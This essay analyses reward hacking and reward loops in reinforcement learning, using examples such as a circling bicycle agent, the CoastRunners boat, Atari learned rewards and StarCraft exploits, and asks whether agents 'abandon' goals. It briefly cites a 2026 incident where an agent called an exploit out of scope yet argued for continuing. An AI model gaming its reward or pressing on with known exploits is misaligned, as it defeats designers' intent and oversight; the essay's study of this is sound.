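The usual link between rewards and goals is computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. The hypothesis doesn't specify whose goals these are. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) calls goals subjective if they are the desires of the agent doing the maximizing, and objective if they are the desires of a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them.

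The formal difference lies in what the preferences rank. The agent's history is a sequence of its observations and actions, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. Write H for the set of all such finite histories. The designer may observe other things, ō₁, ō₂ and so on, and has a different set of histories, H̄. In each case a goal is a preference relation, a rule for which of two options is at least as good as the other:

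- a subjective goal ranks probability distributions over H, the agent's histories
- an objective goal ranks probability distributions over H̄, the designer's histories

Two bicycle rides can have identical leaning and steering throughout but start in different directions, so that one ends at the goal and the other in a field. The agent from the balancing task observes only lean and steering, so both rides give it the same history, and no preference over its histories can favour the ride that reaches the goal. The designer can see where the bicycle went and can prefer that ride. Arriving at the goal is therefore a possible objective goal for this agent but not a possible subjective one. If the agent also observed the direction of the goal, arriving there would become a possible subjective goal too, although this wouldn't show that the agent has it.

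Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation can be written as a reward and a discount exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth concerns how adding the same event to the start of two histories affects the preference between them. The discount in their theorem may vary from step to step, so it is more general than the single γ of the bicycle problem.

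The theorem also works in reverse, so any reward with a suitable discount corresponds to a coherent set of preferences. This includes the bonus that kept the bicycle circling, for which we could write out a consistent ranking that puts long circular rides above short direct ones. But the theorem doesn't establish who holds these preferences. Bowling and colleagues assume that the maximizer holds them in the subjective case and that the designer does in the objective case. They don't derive either assumption from how a learner works.

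A claim that an agent has a goal, or has abandoned one, would be hard to derive from the standard theory of reinforcement learning, because it needs some further account of agents. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has an agreed mathematical model of an environment but no agreed model of an agent. Q-learning doesn't fill this gap, since it is only one method an agent might use. A researcher can prove that circling is the optimal policy in a certain environment without saying anything about the learner that follows it.

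### Target states and success metrics

Part of the confusion comes from the word "goal". It can mean a target state, which is the state of the world that behaviour heads for, such as the bicycle being at its destination, or a success metric, which is the quantity someone or something uses to score the behaviour, such as the return.

In the simplest problems there is little need to separate these meanings. If the only reward is for reaching a certain square, a well-trained agent heads for that square, and people call it "the goal" in both senses. Economists' utility functions encourage the same habit, because a utility function records which outcomes a person prefers and is also the quantity that the theory has the person maximize.

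Potential-based shaping changes the success metric, since the agent now collects reward for every rise in potential, but an optimal agent still heads for the same destination. In the worked example, by contrast, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 changes only how the rewards add up over time, not the rewards themselves, yet the best policy stops heading for the destination and stays on the loop. In a third case, the thirsty agent of Singh and colleagues had water as one of its target states, but the fitness function gave no credit for reaching it.

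Saying that an agent pursues the extra reward in place of the intended goal compares two different kinds of thing. The extra reward is part of a success metric, while the intended goal, in the bicycle's case, is a target state. We can compare like with like by saying that the circling agent's behaviour in the worked example heads for states on the loop rather than the destination, and that the designer trained it on the given return rather than the task return. The agent could only have abandoned the destination if it once had it as its own goal, and neither statement implies that it did.

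### Hackable rewards

It is possible to describe the failure precisely without assigning a goal to the agent at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, do so by comparing two reward functions. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the reward function R₁, and J₂(π) its expected return under R₂. The pair R₁ and R₂ is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

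J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, there are two policies that the reward functions rank in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Taking the task reward as R₁ and the given reward as R₂, the worked example needs only two policies:

| Discount factor γ | Policy | Task return J₁ | Given return J₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Circle for ever | 0 | 50.50 |
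| 0.99 | Go to the goal | 9.80 | 12.77 |
| 0.95 | Circle for ever | 0 | 10.51 |
| 0.95 | Go to the goal | 9.03 | 11.88 |

At γ = 0.99 the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. At γ = 0.95 both rewards rank going to the goal higher, so the pair is unhackable. Adding policies that circle for a while and then leave doesn't change either result, because their returns are weighted averages of those of the two policies in the table.

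The definition includes an environment, some policies and two reward functions, but no learner, so an engineer can establish that a bonus is hackable before training anything. It is symmetric, so swapping R₁ and R₂ gives the same result. Skalse and colleagues call one reward true and the other a proxy, but those labels come from knowing what the designer wants and aren't part of the definition.

Leaving something out of a reward doesn't always make the reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable with respect to the owner's values. A reward of 1 for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values these at 1 and 2.

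This safety depends on the robot having only a few policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, an unhackable pair must either rank every policy in the same order or include a reward function that gives all policies the same return. A policy's return is the sum, over every state and action, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change to the policy will raise one and lower the other, and an agent that can choose actions at random can make arbitrarily small changes. Potential-based shaping keeps the ranking the same because it subtracts the same constant from every policy's return.

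They also argued that when the set of policies is finite, every R₁ has some R₂ that is unhackable with respect to it, doesn't rank all the policies equally and yet gives a different ranking from R₁. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable (2026)* corrects this claim, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. They always do when there are only two policies. In that case, a reward function that ranks one policy above the other must either match R₁'s order or reverse it, and reversing it makes the function hackable. The visit counts also lie on a line in the worked example, because every policy in it is a mixture of circling and leaving.

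A hackable reward may still have the right optimal policy. Suppose we add a second road to the worked example that reaches the goal in six steps and has no bonuses. At γ = 0.95, this slow road is worth 7.74 under both rewards, while circling is worth 10.51 under the given reward and 0 under the task reward. The pair of rewards is now hackable, even though the short road is still the best policy under both. A learner that found the slow road first and then switched to the loop would raise its given return and lose all of its task return. Skalse and colleagues use such a strict definition because learners often stop short of the optimum, but they stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

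*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy is hackable if it is correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, but the policy that is optimal for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy tosses a coin at the decision point to choose between the loop and the short road. The two rewards are correlated under this policy because the step into the goal has the highest reward under both. At γ = 0.99, the one-sided bonus is hackable because circling forever has a lower true return than tossing the coin. At γ = 0.95, it isn't hackable, even with the slow road added, because the best policy for the proxy is also the best for the true reward.

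Neither definition measures how much harm the designer suffers. Marklund and colleagues propose comparing the agent's performance with a baseline, the return the designer would get without deploying any agent. If nobody would otherwise reach the goal in the worked example, the baseline is 0, the same as the task return from circling, so the agent neither helps nor harms the designer. In the earlier three-state example, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step under the true reward. If the environment would have stayed in the common state without an agent, the baseline is 0 per step, so deploying the agent leaves the designer worse off.

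## What would an agent have to be like to abandon a goal?

Suppose a courier firm uses the rewards from the worked example. It pays 1 for every street that brings a courier nearer the address, deducts nothing for streets that lead away from it, and pays 10 for the delivery. Three couriers spend the day riding round the same block and deliver nothing. Anna set out to deliver her parcel, noticed how the pay worked and gave up on the delivery. Ben knew from the start that a customer was waiting, but he preferred the money. Carl has never heard of parcels or customers. He knows only which turns have paid well in the past, and he takes them.

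A map of their routes would show no difference. All three could be said to pursue the bonus "in place of the intended goal", but the phrase means something different in each case:

- Anna dropped the goal. She had it and gave it up.
- Ben overruled the goal. He had access to it and preferred something else.
- Carl left the goal unserved. It was only ever someone else's goal, and his riding didn't achieve it.

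Like Anna and Ben, Carl did not serve the goal, but that is all we can say of him. The same is true of a tabular agent that circles because circling is its optimal policy.

We can't tell from the customer's missing parcel which courier we are dealing with. Großmann (2026) makes a similar point about misalignment, the failure of an AI system to act as people intend, in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Harm alone doesn't show that a system was misaligned, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. He adds that intentions are easy to reconstruct afterwards, so almost any bad result can be called unintended. He recommends judging a system against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. The bicycle case meets this standard because Randløv and Alstrøm had chosen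 the destination before the agent started circling. The agent clearly didn't serve their goal, but whether it also dropped or overruled that goal depends on what the agent is like.

### The phrase in print

Writers on the subject often switch between these meanings within a few lines. Wiewiora describes a learner distracted from "the intended goals", which sounds like Anna, who was thinking about the delivery until the bonus came along. But the optimal policy in his next sentence only leaves a goal unserved. The two sentences are easier to reconcile given his full phrase, "the intended goals in the environment", and his description later in the same note of tasks whose states include "some goal region". His goals are places that the designer intends the learner to reach.

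Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a type of programming error, in its reward function and uses it to get an extremely high reward. "From the agent's point of view, this is not a bug", they write, but simply how the environment works, so exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. The problem is that the formal reward differs from the designer's informal intent. They therefore class reward hacking as a problem of wrong objectives, which would lead to harmful results even with perfect learning and unlimited data, and distinguish it from cases where the objective is right but the agent has learned badly.

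All this fits Carl. But the same section says that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may "intentionally create work", and that an agent with an easy source of reward "won't be inclined to stop". An optimal agent certainly won't stop, but the wording makes it easier to imagine Ben.

Roff (2020) argues more explicitly, in *Expected Utilitarianism*, that what we call a hack "isn't negative from an agent's perspective", because the agent's instructions are to maximize reward and the hack does so. It is a fault only by outside value judgements, such as what the designer wanted. She compares the agent to someone who agrees with Jeremy Bentham that push-pin, a simple game, is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. If this person plays push-pin all day and ignores his children, we say he is doing wrong, but only because we have another goal in mind for him.

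The father differs from the reinforcement learner he is compared to. He knows that he has children, and he could have let that knowledge affect how he spent his day, so he resembles Ben. Roff herself says that a reinforcement learner finds correlations between actions and rewards by trial and error and "does not have reference to the goal".

Recent usage is much the same. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, traces many such surprises to a tension between the designer's implicit goals and the agent's explicit objective. Its example is a household robot whose designer wants everything put away where it belongs but rewards the robot for minimizing visible clutter. The robot might then hide things in the wrong cabinets. Only the designer has the goal of a tidy house, so the robot would have no such goal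 to abandon.

### Four conditions

To drop or overrule a goal, an agent has to meet four conditions:

1. Information: the agent carries information about the goal.
2. Guidance: that information can guide the agent's actions.
3. Ability: the agent is able to reach the goal.
4. A winning rival: something else prevails over the goal.

Carl fails the information condition. The guidance condition is separate, because a system can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. If I put a sticker with my preferred temperature inside a thermostat's casing, the thermostat contains that information but doesn't use it to control the heating.

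The ability condition separates abandoning from failing. A courier whose bicycle breaks down on the way hasn't abandoned the delivery. Similarly, *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, defines aligned actions to include inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful ones, provided that they are genuine attempts to advance the user's goal. The last condition excludes agents that miss the goal for no particular reason, for example because they act at random.

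Dropping a goal also requires that the goal guided the agent's actions earlier, as the delivery guided Anna's when she set out. Overruling doesn't require this, since Ben did it without ever trying to deliver anything.

Consciousness and feelings are not among these conditions, so a machine could in principle meet them all. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, applies a similar test to a language model. It calls a model "intent misaligned" if the model produces one output where the user would prefer another, and is capable both of producing the preferred output and of distinguishing situations where the user wants one from situations where the user wants the other. These two capabilities roughly match the ability and information conditions. The paper uses this definition to avoid asking whether the model has intentions,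 because it is unclear what those would be.

The researchers showed Codex three solved programming problems and then asked it to solve a new one. In some trials the three solutions were correct, and in others each had a subtle bug. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Since Codex did better after correct examples, the researchers concluded that it could write better code than it did after the buggy ones. They also assumed that it could easily learn to detect the instruction, and so could tell what the user wanted. They therefore called it misaligned.

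They also considered that the buggy examples might have been too unfamiliar for Codex to write good code after seeing them, which would make the result a failure of ability. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because Codex had trained on plenty of poor code.

### Checking the conditions against a Q-table

In the worked example at γ = 0.99, after the table has reached its correct values, the agent compares two entries at the decision point, 50.50 for the loop and 12.77 for the direct route. Both are estimates of the given return. The agent fails the information condition because the table has no entry for the task return, and nothing in it represents the fact that somebody wants the agent to arrive. The destination has its own state, so the agent can distinguish it from other places, but that only tells it where it is. Carl has this kind of information too, since he can tell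 one street from another without knowing that a customer lives in one of them.

Giving the agent the missing information about what the designer wants wouldn't be enough. Suppose the designer puts a lamp at the decision point. It shows green when she wants the agent to go to the goal and red when she wants it to circle, perhaps to test its wheels, but she leaves the rewards unchanged. The table now has separate entries for the decision point with a green lamp and with a red lamp. Both sets of entries converge on the same values, 50.50 and 12.77, because the lamp doesn't affect any reward, so the agent circles whatever the lamp's colour.

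The philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action explains what is missing. As Butlin (2022) describes it in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, some internal state of the agent must be correlated with a feature of its surroundings (the information condition), and the agent must learn to behave in a certain way in that state partly because of the correlation (the guidance condition). A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets both conditions. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck in that state because the pellets turn out to be good to eat. In the lamp example, the agent meets the information condition because the green state is correlated with the designer's wish, but it fails the guidance condition because the correlation plays no part in what the agent learns.

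The Codex test would probably classify the lamp agent as misaligned, since the agent can go to the goal and has separate entries for the two situations. That may be a sensible result for engineers who want to know whether a model could do better. But it doesn't show that the agent overruled the designer's wish, because the wish had no influence on the agent that could be overruled.

The agent does meet the ability condition. If it explores by picking a random action one time in ten, it will choose the direct route on about one in twenty visits to the decision point, and that choice takes it to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle is less certain, because their later success with a distant target doesn't show that the agent in their first experiments could have reached one.

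As for the winning rival, 50.50 is higher than 12.77, but both numbers measure the given return. The designer's goal is not part of the comparison.

A harder case arises during training. Suppose the agent finds the direct route first and has tried nothing else. It goes to the goal in episode after episode until a random choice takes it round the loop. One pass followed by the direct route is worth 1 + γ + γ⁴ × 12.77, or about 14.26, so once the agent has learned this, it prefers to make a pass first. Each further pass raises the entry for the loop towards 50.50, and the agent stops going to the goal except through random choices. An observer would have seen an agent that used to deliver and then gave up, as Anna did.

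The agent headed for the destination at first and later stopped, but it chose the highest entry in its table both before and after. Only its estimates changed. If the designer had moved the reward of 10 to some other place during the early episodes, the agent would have learned to go there instead. Suppose Carl used to finish each ride at the customer's door only because that was the best-paid route he had found. When he finds a better-paid one, he stops going to the door, but he hasn't given up on delivering parcels, because he was never trying to deliver them.

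### The task reward is part of the given reward

One could object that the agent did have the intended goal, at least in part, and that it wants to arrive but wants the bonuses more. The agent trained on the designer's reward of 10 for arriving. That reward still affects the table, and if it were large enough, the agent would go to the destination.

But suppose a second designer wants a robot to patrol the approach to a charging station. Her task reward is 1 for each step towards the station, and she is happy for the robot to go back and forth all day. To help it find the station, she adds a shaping reward of 10 for reaching it, which ends the episode. Her robot's given reward is the same as that of the agent in the worked example. If the two learners have the same experiences, they make the same updates and end up with identical tables. The second designer is delighted with the behaviour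 that the first describes as abandoning the goal.

The update rule uses only the sum of the two rewards, which would be the same if their values were swapped, so the agent can't be attached to the task reward in particular.

The objection is right that arriving contributes to the agent's return. If we can say that the agent pursues its return, which is a separate question, then arriving is one way to get some. But then return has been its only goal throughout, and it hasn't abandoned a goal by taking the option that offers more return, just as someone who takes the better paid of two jobs hasn't abandoned the other one.

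A designer could build an agent for which the objection would be stronger. This agent keeps one table for the task reward and another for the shaping reward, and chooses the action with the highest total. At the decision point, its entries would be:

| Choice | Task table | Shaping table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle for ever | 0 | 50.50 | 50.50 |
| Go to the goal | 9.80 | 2.97 | 12.77 |

This agent would circle just as the ordinary Q-learner does. But it has a separate estimate of how well each choice does by the designer's measure, and that estimate affects every decision. Here the task table favours the goal, but the shaping table outweighs it. "Overruled" is a much better description of this agent, although nothing marks the task table as the one the designer cares about. Two agents can therefore behave identically and still deserve different descriptions.

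### Purposes that come from the maker

A second objection is that an artefact can fail at its purpose without having any wishes. A clock can be wrong and a smoke alarm can fail because people made them for a purpose. Randløv and Alstrøm made their agent to ride to a destination, so perhaps that was its purpose in the same sense, and it fell short.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this kind of purpose with a coin detector in an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a US quarter, the detector enters a certain internal state and the machine accepts the coin. Some metal slugs put it into the same state, and we call that a mistake. Suppose someone moves the detector to a machine in Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as a US quarter, so the detector accepts it. In Panama that is the correct response, and accepting a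 US quarter is a mistake.

Nothing inside the detector changed when it crossed the border, so nobody would say that it abandoned quarters in favour of balboas. What counts as a mistake depends on what its owners want it to detect, and the same is true of the two designers' robots. The objection therefore shows that an agent can fail to serve the goal its designer made it for, but it gives us no reason to say that the agent dropped or overruled anything.

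Other philosophers, notably Ruth Millikan, derive a thing's function from its history instead of its owner's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an item's function in this sense as what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. Butlin, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, counts learning from feedback as a similar process. If learning preserves a feature of a system because of the feature's effects, producing those effects is the feature's function.

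Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function in this sense. A leak in a gas hose, a well-known counterexample, persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it. A reward loop is a much better candidate for having a function. Learning preserved the agent's habit of turning back before the goal because the habit led to more given reward. On the historical account, the habit's function is therefore to bring in given reward, and nothing has malfunctioned, because the habit does this as well as any habit could.

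*Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that the historical account has difficulty explaining a newly invented gadget, which plainly has a function although nothing has selected it yet. The designers' intentions probably better explain the purpose of the bicycle agent as a whole, while its history better explains its habits. We can then say that the agent failed to fulfill its designers' purpose because its habits had the effects for which learning had preserved them.

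The objection also has to show that an agent's function gives it a goal. Butlin treats functions and goals as two different ways of being subject to a standard. The heart has the function of pumping blood and can do it well or badly, but it isn't an agent and has no goals. AlexNet, a neural network that labels images, also has a function but no goal. Butlin does attribute goals to reinforcement learners, but he bases this on how their learning responds to reward, not on the designer's intentions.

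Dennett would resist any sharp contrast between the detector and us. He thought that human purposes also come from a designer, natural selection, and so there is no deeper fact about what our thoughts mean than about what the detector's states mean. If he is right, we can't dismiss the agent's purpose just because it came from its designer.

But the four conditions don't depend on where a purpose comes from. Ben got the goal of delivering parcels from his employer, but he could still overrule it, because he knew about it and could have acted on it. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, and a couple who use contraception leave that "purpose" unserved. We wouldn't normally say they had abandoned the goal of having as many descendants as possible, because most couples never had it.

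### Is it just a shorthand?

One might also object that this takes a figure of speech too seriously. Programmers constantly talk about what programs want, and they understand one another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, presents Dennett's defence of the habit. Saying that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen is often a more practical way to predict its next move than describing how the program works. Speaking this way assumes nothing about what the program really is.

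I think this is partly right, and Wiewiora's "distracting" does no harm in a technical note that immediately explains what happens to the policy. But Dennett's defence rests on prediction, and here the shorthand leads to bad predictions. If Ben's customer telephoned and pleaded with him, he might deliver the parcel after all, and a reminder might be enough for Anna. The lamp shows that such appeals have no effect on the tabular agent. Someone told that the agent had abandoned its goal for the bonuses also wouldn't guess that lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95, with every reward unchanged, would make it go straight to the goal. We can predict both results if we describe the agent as maximizing its given return.

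Misdescribing the failure can also lead to the wrong fix. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which it attributes to a badly specified reward, from cases in which language-model agents understand their objectives and safety constraints but set them aside under pressure. For the second problem, it recommends structural measures, such as isolating the agent from the pressure, because correcting the reward isn't enough. Großmann quotes an agent from a hacking incident that the evaluation organization METR investigated in 2026. The agent called the exploit "outside intended scope" but then argued for continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. This agent apparently had information about what people intended, so it may have overruled a goal. The bicycle agent had no such information, and its designers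 needed to correct the reward.

Technical definitions can blur the same distinction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misalignment as an AI system "knowingly" causing harm against its developers' intent. It counts a system as "knowing" the reason for its output if that reason is present in the system or its training process, and it lists an incorrect reward function as one such reason. If a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the document calls this a mistake and not misalignment. But if a tabular agent's circling did some harm because of an incorrect reward function, the agent would count as having caused it knowingly, although nobody had told it about the intended goal and its table contains nothing about harm or anyone's intent. The definition may be useful for tracing a failure to its source, but "knowingly"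 has a much weaker meaning here than in a sentence about Ben.

This matters when people ask who is responsible. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) observe that an agent may learn a policy that is optimal for the environment its designers specified but doesn't fit the purpose of the real domain. One of their examples is a video app that maximizes watch time. They trace the distinctive risks of reinforcement learning to the designer's choices, including the reward and how far ahead the agent should plan. They propose that designers publish "Reward Reports" documenting these choices, so that outsiders can audit them and challenge them in court. For the circling agent in the worked example, such a report would list the designer's choice of a bonus with no matching penalty and a discount factor of 0.99.

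## Does every reward loop come from successful optimization?

A reward loop can also come from failed optimization. In the worked example at γ = 0.95, going to the goal returns 11.88 and circling returns 10.51, but an agent can still learn to circle. Suppose every entry in its value table starts at zero, and it always picks the highest entry, choosing at random only when entries are equal. If it happens to take the loop first, the loop's entry rises above zero while the direct route's entry stays at zero, so the agent circles from then on. This agent misses the designer's goal, and it can't be defended as maximizing the return its designer gave it, because going to the goal would have returned more.

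### How learners get stuck

That agent explores too little. If it picked a random action one time in ten, it would eventually take the direct route, and its table would come to favour that route.

Policy-gradient methods can get stuck even when the agent keeps trying every action. They adjust the probabilities of the agent's actions a little at a time, in whichever direction raises the expected return. Suppose an agent comes to two junctions in a row that look alike, so it turns right with the same probability p at both. Turning right twice leads to the goal, which is worth 10. Turning left twice leads onto a loop worth 4, and one turn each way leads to a dead end worth nothing. The expected return is

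10p² + 4(1 − p)²

If p starts at 0.25, the expected return is 2.875. Raising p to 0.26 would reduce the return to about 2.866, so the method keeps lowering p until the agent always turns left. The loop is a local optimum because any small change to p would reduce the return, although a large one would increase it. If p had started above 2/7 (about 0.286), the same method would have taken the agent to the goal.

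*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2022) discusses a similar trap for self-driving cars. If the penalty for collisions is heavy, a car that still drives badly may correctly learn that it earns more reward by not moving, and it then gets no practice at driving.

An agent may also lack information it needs. The simulated bird kept going in and out of a dark room because its sensor couldn't distinguish the room's two squares. Designers often cut training episodes off after a fixed number of steps without telling the agent how many are left, so situations that differ only in the time left look identical to it.

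Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show what this does to a Q-learner on a grid. Reaching one corner earns 50 and reaching the opposite corner earns 20. Each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing, and the episode ends after three steps. On a third of its visits to a square, the agent is on its last step, so a move that doesn't reach a goal costs 1 and leads to nothing more. On the other visits, the update adds the discounted value of the next square. For squares that aren't next to a goal, the values therefore settle at

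v(s) = ⅔ (−1 + γ max v(s′)) + ⅓ (−1)

A square next to the larger goal has a value of 49. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 31.3 for a square two steps away, 19.7 at three steps and 12.0 at four. An agent four steps away can't arrive in time, so it would do best to stand still. But the table gives moving a positive value, so the agent makes three moves, is penalized for each and gets no reward. When Pardo and colleagues gave the learner a separate table for each time step, it learned to stay put if it couldn't reach a goal.

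In one study, one of the simulated robots trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, got caught in a reward loop. Without discounting or a clock, it learned to stay in place and collect a bonus for staying alive. Adding the remaining time to the robots' input improved their returns on several tasks, especially when the discount factor γ was high.

An agent that lacks information may still be doing as well as it can. In another example from Pardo and colleagues, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but loses 1 at every step afterwards. In a ten-step episode, jumping on the last step earns 1 and jumping on the first earns −8. An agent without a clock can't tell which step is the last, so its best policy is to always wait and earn 0. Waiting is optimal among the policies available to this agent, but an agent with a clock could earn 1 by jumping on the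 last step.

### Comparing the loop with finishing

To find out whether a loop is optimal, we can compare its return with the return from finishing the task, using the given reward, the same starting point and the same γ. If one pass through the loop takes k steps and has a discounted reward of C, repeating it forever is worth C/(1 − γᵏ). If any route to the goal has a higher return, the loop isn't optimal. An engineer who can't find the best route can therefore use the return from any known route as a lower bound on the best return.

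To show that a loop is optimal, we have to compare it with every available policy, because a loop that beats every route to the goal may still be worse than some other loop. In a small environment, a computer can do this by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

For larger problems, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the estimated return of the agent's behaviour with that of a version changed just enough to remove the undesirable part. If the undesirable version has the higher estimated return, the reward function probably has a loophole. They also object that the term "reward hacking" unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed function. This is reasonable when the agent has optimized correctly, and their comparison helps to establish whether it has.

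The right repair depends on whether the loop is optimal. At γ = 0.99 in the worked example, more exploration would only help the agent find the loop sooner. The designer has to change the reward, for instance to potential-based shaping, or change the environment so that the agent can't turn back. At γ = 0.95, the agent that never tried the direct route needs to explore. Raising the goal reward from 10 to 1,000 wouldn't help, because the agent never reaches the goal.

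Randløv and Alstrøm's account of the bicycle shows that circling earned reward, but not that it was optimal. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of c for every step towards the goal. Circling earns the bonus on half the steps, so circling forever is worth c/(2(1 − γ)), averaged over starting points on the lap. Riding straight to a goal N steps away earns the bonus on every step, worth c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), plus any reward for arriving. The straight ride is therefore worth more whenever γᴺ is below one half.

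With γ = 0.99, the value Randløv used in her macro-actions paper, riding to the goal is a better policy than circling if the goal is at least 69 steps away. The target that the bicycle eventually reached was 1,000 metres away, a ride of about 357 seconds. To get there in fewer than 69 steps, the agent would have to steer only once every five seconds or so, and it would surely fall off. Circling would be better only if the goal were much nearer or γ much higher.

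This calculation leaves out the time needed to turn and the risk of falling, which may have been lower on a steady curve. The first experiments may also have used other settings. Still, the bicycle's loop was quite possibly suboptimal, in which case the agent was also failing to maximize the reward blamed for the loop.

### The boat race

The evidence about the racing boat is better. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people think the aim is to finish quickly and, if possible, ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

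The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It turned in a large circle and timed its movement to knock them over just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone can by completing the course in the normal way.

The comparison with human players is weak evidence about optimality, since they may have been trying to win the race instead of maximizing their score. The other comparison is more useful because it shows that finishing normally would have scored less, so more practice or a better learner would not have fixed the problem as long as the aim was a high score. But neither comparison rules out a better loop, perhaps one with fewer fires and collisions.

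A higher score also doesn't guarantee a higher return, because late points add as much to a score as early ones. In the worked example at γ = 0.95, an agent that circles for 1,000 steps collects 500 points and one that goes to the goal collects 13, yet going to the goal has the higher return. The boat's scores make it likely that looping had a higher return than finishing did under the given reward, but we would also need the discount factor and the timing of the points to be sure.

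### Learned rewards in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried more systematically to separate bad rewards from bad learning. Their agents played nine Atari games without access to the score. Their reward came from a reward model, a neural network that learned from a judge's choices between pairs of 1.7-second clips. In most runs the judge was a program that preferred the clip with more points.

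If an agent trained on a learned reward plays badly, the reward model may have failed to fit the judgements, or the agent may have failed to maximize the learned reward. Human judges may also make labelling mistakes or want something other than a high score. To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took some from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning during training. As the new agents trained, their learned reward rose dramatically while their true score collapsed.

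Marklund and colleagues describe two of the resulting loops. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped towards him and missed, which suggests that it also received learned reward for nearly catching him.

The rising reward shows that these agents were getting better at what they trained on, so the fault lay mainly in the reward. Staying on the ladder may still not have been the best possible policy, since an agent can improve for a long time and then settle on a local optimum. But there is no particular reason to think a more thorough search for learned reward would have led the agents back to the key.

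Continuing to train the reward model fixed the reward hacking because judges could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common in the agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in score with this method, but found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

Human judges also introduced reward loops. They tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the judges gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

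### Reward, environment or search

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it within the rules but in a way the designer didn't want. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment is too loosely constrained, and the agent uses a bug or an omission to bypass the task. Designers generally fix the first kind by changing the reward and the second by changing the environment.

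Their survey has an example of each from the computer game StarCraft II, in which researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles. The reward counted damage to an enemy's health or shields, and some enemies had shields that grew back. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let their shields recover and damage them again. The scoring caused this reward loop. In experiments without shaping, the agents' rewards rose as the researchers had hoped, but the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought quite well. The researchers fixed this by changing how the environment treated its boundary. If they had penalized the agents for leaving instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the case as a flawed reward.

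The boat example shows why the boundary is unclear. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the course had lacked a lagoon. A designer could therefore stop the loop by changing either the points or the course.

A reward loop that looks like a clever exploit may arise partly because the agent failed to find a better policy. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition based on a dungeon game, many high-scoring agents camped on the early levels and killed monsters instead of going deeper. Dharna and colleagues say that these agents successfully optimized the score. But the score also rewards going deeper, so an agent skilled enough to survive there might have scored more. Camping may have been only the best policy that these agents had found.

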